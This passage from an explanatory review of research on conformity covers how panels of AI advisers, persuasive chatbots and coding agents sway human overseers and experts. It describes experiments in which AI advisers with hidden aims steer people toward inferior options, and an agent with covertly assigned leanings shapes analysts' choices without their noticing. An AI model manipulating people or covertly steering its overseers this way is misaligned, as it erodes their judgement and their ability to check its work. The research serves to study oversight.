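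The effect on confidence was clearer. By the last round, people who had watched dissent spread had gained significantly more confidence than people in the minority condition. One wrote, "When others started joining the minority, I felt I must have missed something." The software had changed the supporters' instructions on a fixed schedule, so their conversion was not evidence about which answer was right. Other participants found the sudden reversals confusing and said they had gone along without being fully convinced.

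Lee and Lee also looked for evidence of Moscovici's theory that majorities produce compliance and minorities produce conversion. Participants rated how far they had answered against their true beliefs and how far those beliefs had changed. Neither rating differed reliably between the conditions. On the factual questions, 33% of people in the minority condition (14 people) stayed on the opponent's side of their starting point after every round, compared with 24% (10 people) in the majority condition. Lee and Lee see this as a possible sign of conversion, but the difference is only four people. They also didn't follow up with participants to see whether the changes lasted.

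People rated the chatbots higher for trust and usefulness in the minority condition than in the majority condition. Lee and Lee interpret this as credit for the dissenting chatbot. However, the ratings were averages for all three chatbots, and the dissenter scored slightly lower than the two that agreed with the participant. People may just have preferred a group that was mostly on their side. Still, the gap was small even though the dissenter kept contradicting them, which is encouraging for oversight.

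Lee and Lee's April 2026 workshop paper, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, reports the same experiment with the same 127 people, so it isn't a replication. It reports that opinions changed least in the minority condition. In the full results, they changed slightly less under spreading dissent, but the difference between the two conditions wasn't significant.

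In comments reported in the workshop paper, some participants dismissed the chatbots that supported them as "yes-men" and considered the lone opponent more independent. An AI reviewer that sides with the engineer may therefore add little to her confidence if she thinks it agrees with everyone. It would help her more if it had reached its verdict before seeing hers.

### An AI that lets itself be persuaded

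A chatbot can also influence people by responding to someone else's argument. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had 480 people in Japan discuss healthy eating with a chatbot that tried to persuade them. Most of them had company, in the form of a second chatbot called Yuu, which played the part of another person's peer and began by expressing doubts. The researchers compared four versions, with 120 people in each:

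1. The participant talked to the persuading chatbot alone.
2. Yuu first had a friendly chat with the participant about everyday habits, then accepted the persuader's argument in the third of five turns.
3. Yuu had the same friendly chat but never accepted the argument.
4. Yuu accepted the argument in the third turn without having chatted beforehand.

Before the conversation, participants rated their eating habits on a five-point scale. Afterwards, they rated the habits they would like to have, also on a five-point scale. After a friendly chat, their ratings rose 0.63 points more if Yuu gave in than if it held out. Without the chat, Yuu's giving in had a significantly smaller effect, by 0.43 points. Participants also reread the conversation afterwards and rated how far they had accepted the argument at the time of each of their messages. These ratings jumped in the third turn, when Yuu gave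 in, but Yuu's change of mind may have affected how participants remembered their own.

A persuaded Yuu didn't change people's attitudes significantly more than having no companion, although the paper's title suggests that people follow an AI that has been persuaded. Compared with having no companion, the average change with a persuaded Yuu was about 0.27 points higher with the friendly chat and about 0.16 points lower without it. The only significant difference was with an unpersuaded Yuu, which reduced the change in attitudes by 0.36 points.

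This is some evidence that an AI ally can help people resist persuasion by another AI. But the advice they resisted was to eat regular, balanced meals, which is presumably good advice for most people. Likewise, an AI reviewer that shares an overseer's doubts could help her keep an objection whether it is right or wrong. The effect of the friendly chat also matters for workplaces where people talk to the same assistant every day, since familiarity might lead them to give too much weight to the assistant's new answer when it changes its answer.

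### Groups in which most members are AI

In all these conversations, one person faced a few machines. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 24 that contained both people and AI agents. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired the members at random, and both partners wrote a sentence describing the same abstract shape. They then saw each other's descriptions and earned more money the more similar the descriptions were. Participants knew that a partner might be an AI agent but not how many agents there were.

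The share of AI agents ranged from 0% to 75%. Agreement on a description was slightly stronger with 12.5% AI than in the all-human group, fell when the share was a third or a half, and recovered at 75%. The group with 12.5% AI used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 75% AI preferred "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". When AI agents made up a third or more of the group, people moved further towards the agents' way of describing the shape than the agents moved towards the people's.

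After the game, participants reviewed nine of their rounds, guessed whether each partner had been a person or an AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. In the groups with up to 50% AI, they were less willing if they thought the partner was an AI. In the group with 75% AI, they were more willing if they thought so, by 0.88 points on a five-point scale. But people in that group agreed less with the final description than people in the group with 12.5% AI, which suggests they were complying more than they were persuaded.

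Chen and colleagues describe people who at first resist expressions that seem to come from AI and gradually yield, but the ratings come from different groups, not from the same people over time. They apparently tested only one group at each share of AI, and the group with 75% AI included just six people. The reversal could therefore reflect the habits of a few individuals.

The game also paid people for matching their partners, which gave them a good reason to adopt the most common description. No description was correct, so they lost nothing by giving up their own. The refund change, however, will make the shop pay some refunds twice no matter how many AI reviewers call it "safe", so the engineer can lose a great deal by agreeing with them.

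## Panels of AI advisers on questions with a right answer

When a question has a right answer, researchers can count how often people abandon a correct judgement because AI systems contradict it, and how often they correct a mistaken one. Tsuchiya and Baba did this with panels of up to five AI advisers, in the experiment closest to the engineer's situation.

### Predictions about income, reoffending and dating

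The experiment ran in Japanese with 348 participants. Each made 50 predictions of one kind, first alone and then again after reading the advice. Some judged from a profile whether an American in the mid-1990s earned more than $50,000 a year. Others judged whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their partner again.

Each adviser was a decision tree, not a chatbot. A decision tree is a simple program that reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests, and each one got 35 of the 50 cases right. GPT-4o turned the three features that had most influenced a tree's prediction into a short explanation. Participants had to pick out the features each adviser mentioned, so they couldn't easily skip the explanations. Participants' own first answers were right 64% of the time on average, so a typical participant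 would have done better by always copying one adviser.

The table shows how often people kept a correct answer when the advice was wrong (RSR) and how often they switched from a wrong answer to the advised one when the advice was correct (RAIR). When a panel was split, the majority's answer counted as the advice.

| Task | Measure | One adviser | Three, unanimous | Three, one dissenting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
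| Income | RSR | 49% | 21% | 60% |
| | RAIR | 59% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | RSR | 73% | 42% | 75% |
| | RAIR | 36% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | RSR | 56% | 32% | 65% |
| | RAIR | 42% | 59% | 37% |

People gave up most of their correct answers when every adviser on the panel gave the same wrong answer. They kept about two to three times as many when one adviser disagreed with the wrong majority. But a dissenter also made people less willing to accept a majority that was right, and RAIR fell by 44 points on the income task, 23 on reoffending and 22 on dating.

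The dissenting adviser didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad. When they initially disagreed with the advisers, they ended up right more often with a unanimous panel (57%, 53% and 57% on the three tasks) than with a split one (51%, 47% and 48%), though only the difference on the income task was statistically significant.

The questions had only two possible answers, so an adviser that broke with a majority opposing the participant had to agree with the participant. Every dissenter in these RSR and RAIR figures was therefore an ally, like the confederate who answered correctly in Asch's experiment. The results can't show whether an AI system that objected for a different, mistaken reason would also help. The ally also gave a written explanation, so it may have offered people a new argument as well as support.

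### Panels of five

Five advisers gave a less tidy picture:

| Task | Measure | Unanimous | One dissenting | Two dissenting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | RSR | 20% | 51% | 68% |
| | RAIR | 99% | 80% | 31% |
| Reoffending | RSR | 58% | 50% | 84% |
| | RAIR | 68% | 35% | 22% |
| Dating | RSR | 44% | 62% | 67% |
| | RAIR | 63% | 43% | 24% |

On the reoffending task, people kept fewer correct answers with one ally than with none. The only significant difference in RSR was on the income task, between unanimous panels and panels with two dissenters. The drop in good corrections was much clearer, as RAIR fell significantly on all three tasks by the time two advisers dissented. After a three-to-two split, people's final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

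Adding advisers did not reliably make people switch more often overall. On income, for example, people who initially disagreed switched 54% of the time with one adviser, 64% with three and 60% with five, and none of these differences was significant. Larger panels are less often unanimous, so an average over all cases combines strong and weak pressure to switch. When the panel was unanimous, five advisers had only slightly more influence than three, much as Asch found that extra opponents beyond the third made little difference.

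Three advisers improved accuracy over one, from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task and from 64% to 68% on the dating task. Five advisers did not significantly improve accuracy over one on any task.

### Confidence, faces and names

Participants' average confidence rose by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 6 after unanimous advice from three advisers, and fell by about 0.2 after split advice. In panels of five, one dissenter was enough to prevent a significant rise, and two dissenters lowered confidence on the questions about income and reoffending. These averages include cases in which the advisers agreed with the participant from the start, so they can't show whether people who gave in believed their new answers.

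Tsuchiya and Baba also gave 88 new participants a three-adviser panel with photographs of faces, human names and a conversational tone. One participant complained that an adviser called William "felt a bit pushy", but on average these features had no significant effect on accuracy or on any measure of reliance. RSR was 43%, 74% and 56% on the three tasks, compared with 38%, 68% and 58% for the plain panels. With only about 30 people per task, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

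### How much of this is due to unanimity

Tsuchiya and Baba chose how many advisers each participant had, but not when those advisers would agree. The cases on which the advisers agreed probably differed from the rest. Suppose a profile describes a married executive with a doctorate who works 55 hours a week. All three advisers will probably predict a high income. If the person earned less than $50,000, a participant who answered "less" had little evidence for that answer and may have guessed. That participant might well switch even if only one adviser disagreed.

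Many correct first answers were probably lucky guesses. If people either know an answer or guess between two options, a first-answer accuracy of 64% means they know 28% of the answers and guess the other 72%, half of them correctly. More than half of their correct first answers (36 out of 64) would then be luck. This model is crude, but it makes the low RSR look less alarming, because it is sensible to drop a guess when three advisers disagree with it.

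Unanimous mistakes were also rare, so some of the averages are based on few people. For unanimous panels of five in the dating task, RSR averaged 44% with a standard deviation of 53 points. Scores between 0% and 100% can't vary that much in a group of ten or more people with that average, so at most nine of the 32 participants contributed to the average. Four people who kept every correct answer and five who kept none would produce these figures. For unanimous panels of three in the reoffending task, the average of 42% came from at most 23 of 29 participants, most of whom must have scored either 0% or 100%. The drop in RSR appeared on all three tasks with three advisers, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

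### The same cases with agreement shown or hidden

A better test would show some people that the AI verdicts agree and hide this from others who judge the same cases. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photographs alone, from its specifications alone, and from both together. Every participant saw the verdict based on both, and half also saw the other two. The researchers selected cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the other two agreed, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be correct.

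When the partial verdicts agreed, showing them made people more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. The share of correct advice that people followed rose from 70.8% to 80.0%, and the share of wrong advice that they rejected fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. For every 100 such cars, people would accept about seven more correct verdicts and miss about three more errors. Accuracy rose by nearly four points, but only because the AI was right more often than it was wrong.

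This supports Tsuchiya and Baba's conclusion that visible agreement makes people more likely to follow wrong advice, and it rules out the main alternative explanation, that unanimous cases are simply different. However, the evidence on wrong advice comes from only eight cars whose partial verdicts agreed.

The two experiments conflict on the effect of dissent. People rejected wrong advice 46.7% of the time when they saw the partial verdicts disagree and 46.2% of the time when they did not see the disagreement. The rates were this close even though one of the disagreeing verdicts contradicted the overall verdict, which gave visible support to anyone inclined to reject it.

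Timing may explain the difference. Mishra and colleagues showed the advice together with the car and never asked for a first answer, so participants had no stated answer for an adviser to support. People may also have seen the partial verdicts as steps in one system's work, whereas Tsuchiya and Baba presented separate advisers. Mishra and colleagues add that the screen did not explain what a disagreement meant, and that the verdicts based on photographs leaned towards "reasonable", which may have made their dissent less informative. A dissenting AI reviewer may likewise be less helpful to approvers who see the AI assessments before forming their own view than to an engineer who has already written down an objection.

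### Vote counting and social pressure

Tsuchiya and Baba argue that people both counted votes and responded to social influence. One way to check this is to calculate the effect of pure vote counting. If a participant is right 64% of the time and independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, then by Bayes' rule one opposing adviser should lower the participant's confidence from 64% to 43%. Two opponents and an ally should have the same effect, because the ally cancels out one opponent. Three opponents should lower confidence to 12%.

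The results for three advisers roughly fit this. People with an ally against two opponents kept about as many correct answers as people who faced a single adviser, or slightly more. The fit is worse across all panel sizes. The table below averages the switch rates for the three tasks:

| Advisers against and for the participant | Margin | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against, 0 for | 1 | 43% |
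| 2 against, 1 for | 1 | 36% |
| 3 against, 2 for | 1 | 26% |
| 3 against, 0 for | 3 | 68% |
| 4 against, 1 for | 3 | 51% |
| 5 against, 0 for | 5 | 73% |

If people weighed the votes perfectly, only the margin would affect them, but they switched less often when the same margin included advisers who agreed with them. Perhaps they looked at the proportion of advisers against them, or perhaps an ally gave them an argument or the courage to keep their answer. The rows compare different people and cases, and Tsuchiya and Baba did not test these differences in switching, so the results only suggest that unanimity itself matters.

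They base their own case on other evidence. They point out that people relied on the advisers most in the income task, where people may have thought AI knew the most. They also note that accuracy didn't keep rising with panel size, though they would expect it to if people were just counting votes. This second argument is weak. All the trees learned from the same 500 cases, so their errors probably overlapped, and extra votes would then have added little.

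The questionnaire ratings are also weak evidence. Nine groups had several advisers, counting the three with human-like panels. People who felt more pressure from the AI switched significantly more often in two of these groups, and people who thought the AI was more intelligent than they were did so in three. Most groups showed no clear link, and Tsuchiya and Baba calculated 24 such correlations, so about one would look significant by chance. Average pressure ratings were low, between 1.0 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and did not rise significantly with panel size.

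Participants' comments are more persuasive. One wrote that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring", and another described changing an answer after thinking in terms of a majority vote. But most of the evidence concerns informational influence, which is hard to distinguish in practice from counting votes, since in both cases people take agreement as a sign of correctness. Normative influence seems to have played a smaller part, as one would expect among people who answered alone.

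Studies with much easier tasks give stronger evidence that disagreeing with AI can itself be uncomfortable. In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson (2025) ran four studies in which 1,445 crowdworkers classified simple images. People could do the task perfectly without help, yet a substantial share followed AI recommendations that were plainly wrong. In the researchers' statistical analysis, discomfort at disagreeing with the AI partly explained this.

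An earlier conference paper by Liel and Zalmanson, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement*, reports the rate as 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks across three studies. Asch's subjects yielded to a lone human opponent on only 3.6% of critical trials. The comparison is loose, because some crowdworkers may have followed the AI to save effort, but it suggests that one AI system can create some of the pressure that it takes several people to create in person.

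Liel and Zalmanson also found that people conformed less when they thought their decisions had larger real-world effects. This fits the lower switch rates in the reoffending task, where Tsuchiya and Baba reminded participants that such predictions matter in the real world. One participant in that task wrote, "I couldn't let the AI take responsibility". People whose job is to stop harmful mistakes may therefore be harder to sway than these experiments suggest.

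### AI advisers compared with human ones

None of Tsuchiya and Baba's participants faced a human panel, so their results can't show whether people yield more to AI majorities than to human ones. Kitadai and Nakamoto (2026), in *The Conformity Effects of AI-Generated Advice on Individual Choice*, registered an experiment to test this. They planned to have people count objects such as apples in pictures that AI systems tend to misread, then give them advice from one or several people, or from one or several AI systems. The planned laboratory sample of 240 could reliably detect only large differences, such as 30% of people changing their answers in one group and 53% in another. The main outcome counts any change of answer, so it wouldn't distinguish changes that improved an answer from changes that made it worse.

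In one experiment in *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), 516 people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI model that was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. Some also saw a second opinion, which always came from a crowdworker but was labelled as coming from either another crowdworker or another AI model. The label made no significant difference to how much people relied on the first AI.

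In most versions of the experiment, second opinions made people less likely to follow the first AI when it was wrong, but in all versions they also made people less likely to follow it when it was right. Accuracy never improved, and it fell significantly in two of the four versions. Tsuchiya and Baba found the same trade-off between RSR and RAIR, though Lu and colleagues couldn't calculate those measures because they didn't collect participants' initial answers.

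The results differ on the effect of agreement. A second opinion that matched the AI's verdict didn't make people follow it more, and sometimes they followed it less. One possible reason is that participants rushed. The median participant finished all 20 reviews, each nearly 300 words long, in 206 seconds. That is about ten seconds per review, too fast to read them properly, so we may learn little from these results about an overseer who studies a case before deciding.

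In another experiment, with 336 people, Lu and colleagues let some participants request second opinions. Among those who requested at least one, over-reliance fell without a matching rise in under-reliance, but only if the second opinions came from people who usually agreed with the AI. The result is promising, although people who ask for a second opinion may already be more careful than others.

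### Quiz teams with two AI partners

Experienced people with a real interest in the outcome gave up far fewer correct answers. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) held two quiz tournaments in which 23 practised trivia players formed nine teams, each with two AI partners per game. On part of the quiz, a team first agreed on an answer, then saw both AI answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then made its final choice. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, compared with 59.4% for a randomly chosen AI partner.

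Teams kept 98% of their correct answers, but this overstates their resistance because it includes questions on which the AI partners agreed with them. When both partners gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned just over 10% of their correct answers. That is an RSR of a little under 90%, far above the 21% to 42% that Tsuchiya and Baba found against unanimous panels of three.

Several differences could account for the gap. Someone who works out that nitrogen lies midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table has good reason to be certain, whereas nobody can be certain from a short profile that a stranger will reoffend. The players could also confer with human teammates, and they saw their AI partners make mistakes during a tournament. Gor and colleagues observed real games without varying these conditions, so they can't say which condition protected the players. The engineer falls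 between the two groups. She knows software better than most people in Japan know American incomes in the 1990s, but she has only a suspicion about the refund change, not an answer she can recognise as right.

Agreement between the AI partners still mattered to the players. An annotator who studied video recordings of the games judged it the main reason for 54.8% of the decisions to revise an answer, and the players' own knowledge the main reason for 35.0%. Teams switched 82% of the time when both partners gave the same correct answer, but only 45% of the time when the partners disagreed, even when one of them was right.

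An AI ally was especially harmful when the team was wrong. When one partner repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. The engineer's suspicion is right, so an AI reviewer that shared it would help her. If the shop had used a single queue and the change had been safe, the same support could have led her to block it unnecessarily.

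## Expert overseers and confident wording

Expertise may be one reason the trivia players gave up fewer correct answers than Tsuchiya and Baba's participants. That would be good news, since organisations usually choose overseers who know the work. But many of those overseers, such as radiologists reading scans, rely more on judgement than on recall.

### Clinicians who copy wrong colleagues

Medical researchers have adapted Asch's idea to clinical tasks. In *Conformity of behaviors among medical students*, Beran, McLaughlin and colleagues (2012) had students practise drawing fluid from a simulated knee with a needle. Some students saw needle holes in the wrong place and could assume their peers had made them. *Experiences of pressure to conform in postgraduate medical education*, which summarises this research, reports that most of these students put the needle in the same wrong place.

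A second experiment tested medical and nursing students on vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure. Confederates announced incorrect values, and most students in both groups then reported the same values. *Group Conformity in Interprofessional Teams*, the thesis behind this experiment, argues that nursing students are under more pressure to conform than medical students. If that is right, an overseer's standing in the organisation, as well as her skill, may affect whether she gives in.

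All these participants were still learning, and learners have good reason to assume that other people know better. Beran (2015), in *Research Advances in Conformity to Peer Pressure*, describes conformity as a "negative side effect of medical education". The experiments suggest that having some training doesn't prevent conformity, but they don't show whether long experience does.

### Specialists given wrong AI advice

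The best-known test of experience is a 2023 mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the researchers had made up but presented as the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

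| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when it was wrong | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 points |

When the advice was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got most of those images wrong. Only five radiologists were very experienced, so their figure is uncertain. All the radiologists saw the advice before giving any rating, so RSR cannot be calculated. Some might have misjudged the same images without advice, and correct advice probably helped the radiologists reach their scores of around 80%, so the falls from those scores may overstate the harm from wrong advice.

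Studies in other specialties had similar results. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after being warned that the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved overall performance but led readers to accept wrong suggestions on hard cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports on a simulation in which correct AI advice greatly improved the decisions of 223 health professionals, but incorrect advice made their decisions less accurate than when they had no AI advice. The same review notes that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when the output is harder to check.

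In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave their reasons for changing ratings after seeing an AI system's output. They said about equally often that the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than their first judgement. When they changed only how confident they felt, the usual reason was trust in the AI. That could be a problem for oversight, because a reassured reader has less reason to look again, even though the rating on record is still her own.

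Experts also use AI advice to correct mistakes. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 physicians answered questions about a patient with chest pain, then revised their answers with help from GPT-4. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white man as the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman. In other cases, physicians seem to have ignored good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. Training doctors only to resist AI might make them ignore good advice more often.

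### Fifty analysts and one agent with a coin-flip opinion

Medical studies usually give the expert a short suggestion, but an AI agent that works alongside an expert for an hour has many more chances to influence her. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) starts from the common assumption that the agent does the work while the expert still makes the important decisions. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, which means estimating from data what effect something has had.

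Each analyst advised a fictional farming cooperative on a programme that gives farmers expert advice. About 40% of members had signed up. The board wanted to know whether to extend or end the programme, and considered it worthwhile if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. The analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8.

The board hadn't defined productivity or chosen a method, so the analysts had to make four decisions along the way. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options, all of which a competent analyst could defend. The Chinese technology site 新智元 (2026), in *现实版“思想钢印”！*, gives the results for each decision:

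| Decision | Options | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | All equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Change over time, or levels adjusted for other differences | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Those enrolled, or the whole membership | 81% |

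A virtual coin flip decided which option each analyst's agent would favour on each decision. Hidden instructions told the agent to raise that option, make the best honest case for it, and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. It wasn't allowed to invent data or conceal unfavourable results. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), none of the analysts guessed that the agent had been assigned its views.

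The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Because chance alone would have produced 50%, Herdagdelen and colleagues also calculated how much the coin flip changed the probability of choosing a given option, and found a change of 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). One interpretation is that the coin flip determined 72% of the decisions and the analysts' own preferences happened to match it in half of the remaining 28%, which adds up to 86%.

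### When the agent contradicted an analyst

Much of that influence came before the analysts had taken a side, so they weren't yielding in the ordinary sense. According to KIberblick, the agent stated its preference first on 77% of decisions, and on 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

The engineer's situation is closer to 38 cases in which an analyst expressed a preference before the agent did. Analysts switched 60% of the time (about 12 of 20 cases) when the agent then argued for the other option, and 6% of the time (about one of 18) when it agreed. Herdagdelen and colleagues put the difference at 53 points. With so few cases, the true rate under opposition could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Even 40% would be high for professionals who had already said what they preferred.

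One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a detailed plan before giving it to Claude to carry out. Claude built the analysis but argued against two of the plan's decisions and for alternatives. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

A single agent that argued its case made specialist analysts switch almost as often (60%) as three unanimous advisers made laypeople switch in Tsuchiya and Baba's study (68%). However, the analysts had less reason to hold their position, because both options were defensible.

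### What the analysts remembered

After the task, the analysts explained their choices without access to the conversation. They remembered most of the choices correctly. But 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Asking people how much they relied on AI therefore gives an incomplete picture of its influence, as Turner points out. Asch's subjects similarly underestimated how often they had followed the group. Analysts' confidence ratings wouldn't reveal much either, since those who followed the agent on all four decisions averaged 71 out of 100 and those who resisted at least once averaged 73.

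Repeating the arguments doesn't prove that the analysts were persuaded, because someone who has to justify a choice will naturally use the best argument she has heard, even if she went along only to finish the job. Herdagdelen and colleagues therefore leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just complied.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it opposed this, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The agent's leaning also seemed to make analysts 23 points more willing to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but this result was even less certain. By then, the earlier decisions had largely determined the estimate, and each could move it by several points in a case where the threshold was only 3% to 4%. The four coin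 flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An overseer who scrutinises only the last step could approve a conclusion that the AI system had already determined in earlier steps.

### How far the trial applies to oversight

Since neither option was wrong, the trial can't show how often experts give up a correct judgement. It also used only one AI agent, which was instructed to take a side. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to the cooperative and its data, which were synthetic. An overseer who has worked on the same system for years would have more knowledge to weigh against the agent's argument.

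KIberblick also reports that Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Researchers register plans so they can't later pick the analysis that gives the best result, and registering late weakens that protection. It's hard to see how late registration could have produced a 72-point effect, but it is a reason to be more cautious about the smaller effects.

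The instruction to take a side is less artificial than it sounds, because the agent had a leaning even when the researchers didn't assign one. It chose the same five options in 91% of those runs. Suppose two analysts at one company use agents that share such a default, and each analyst follows it on 86% of decisions. They will make the same four choices about a third of the time, compared with 6% if they chose at random. Their manager might take this agreement as independent confirmation. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, which could also make safety reviews of AI less independent.

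Another 11 analysts worked without the AI agent, and six of them (55%) made serious errors in method or code, compared with three of the 50 (6%) who used it. They also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. According to 新智元, these 11 chose to work without AI, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the agent prevented many mistakes even as it steered analysts' choices between reasonable options.

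### Whether experience reduced the effect

IT之家 reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI didn't reliably reduce the agent's influence. That seems to conflict with the mammogram study, in which very experienced radiologists resisted better.

Part of the reason may be that the trial couldn't detect a modest benefit. Everyone had passed a test of causal inference, and 90% rated themselves as proficient or expert. About 15 people, just under a third, had no more than two years' experience of data analysis. With groups this small, the researchers could easily have missed a ten-point difference between junior and senior analysts.

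The tasks also differ in how experience can help. A radiologist who has read thousands of mammograms may see that an image doesn't fit the suggested rating. An analyst choosing between two defensible measures of productivity can't learn from experience which one is correct, although experience might help them think of arguments for the measure that the agent didn't mention. If experience protects people by exposing errors, it should help mainly when there is an error they can see.

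*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) adds some evidence for this. Twenty professionals with varying data science skills completed a hiring test with an AI agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and accepted that they would finish less. A study of 20 people can't establish how large this difference is, but it does point to the decision to spend time checking, which years of experience don't guarantee.

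The engineer knows enough to suspect the refund change, and she could confirm her suspicion by checking how the servers handle their queues. But if her company measures her by how many changes she approves each day, it discourages her from checking. Her expertise would then protect the shop less than her years of experience suggest.

### The persuasive strength of AI

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues that tested whether an AI agent could win support for a worse option, which Herdagdelen and colleagues didn't test. The 233 participants were ordinary people rather than experts. They made everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or responding to criticism at work, each with one best option and three inferior ones. Some consulted a neutral AI adviser, and others consulted one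 with a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option.

The advisers with hidden aims multiplied the odds that people preferred the inferior option by about five to eight. Preferences shifted by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and up to 20 in emotional ones. Most participants still found these advisers helpful. In financial decisions, 86.8% said so when the adviser had only the hidden aim, and 78.9% when it also used established influence tactics. People who feel well advised are unlikely to report a problem, so user satisfaction is a poor way to detect bad AI advice.

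*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The experts were the persuaders, so the study doesn't show whether expert listeners would resist. But it matters for an overseer who has to defend her objection in front of a manager, who may side with the AI panel because its case is better written.

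Persuasiveness isn't a reliable sign of truth. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study of almost 77,000 people in Britain by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims. A reader who can't check every claim may take the number of claims as a sign of knowledge. The engineer could do the same with her three reviewers' observations.

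### What an assured tone should count for

"This change is safe" sounds more convincing than "this change is probably safe, though I haven't seen the server configuration". An engineer should give the first more weight only if the AI reviewer is right more often when it sounds sure.

Take the earlier example, in which she is 80% sure that the change is unsafe and a reviewer is right 70% of the time. Suppose the reviewer sounds sure in two-thirds of its replies and is right in 80% of those. In the rest it hedges, and is right only half the time. This gives the same overall accuracy of 70%, but its tone now carries information:

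- If it sounds sure that the change is safe, her odds fall from 4 to 4 × (0.2 / 0.8) = 1, so she should be 50% sure.
- If it hedges, her odds stay at 4 × (0.5 / 0.5) = 4, so she should remain 80% sure.
- If it always sounds sure, its tone is worthless and she should be 63% sure, as before.

Researchers call a source calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a calibrated reviewer is right nine times in ten when it says it is 90% sure. An overseer can also use the tone of an uncalibrated reviewer, as long as the reviewer sounds surer when it is right than when it is wrong. She can't learn whether it does from a single reply, so she needs a record of its past replies on similar cases, with the outcomes.

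### Experiments that vary how sure an adviser sounds

Without such a record, people tend to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, asked people to compare two financial advisers who had estimated the chances that various shares would rise. They tended to prefer the one who gave more extreme estimates, even though that adviser was overconfident.

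People can also lose trust in a confident speaker who turns out to be wrong. *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments in which people initially believed confident witnesses more than hesitant ones. When witnesses turned out to be wrong about something, the confident ones lost more credibility, and a hesitant witness could end up more credible than a confident one who had made the same mistake. This correction depends on people discovering the error, and overseers seldom get prompt feedback.

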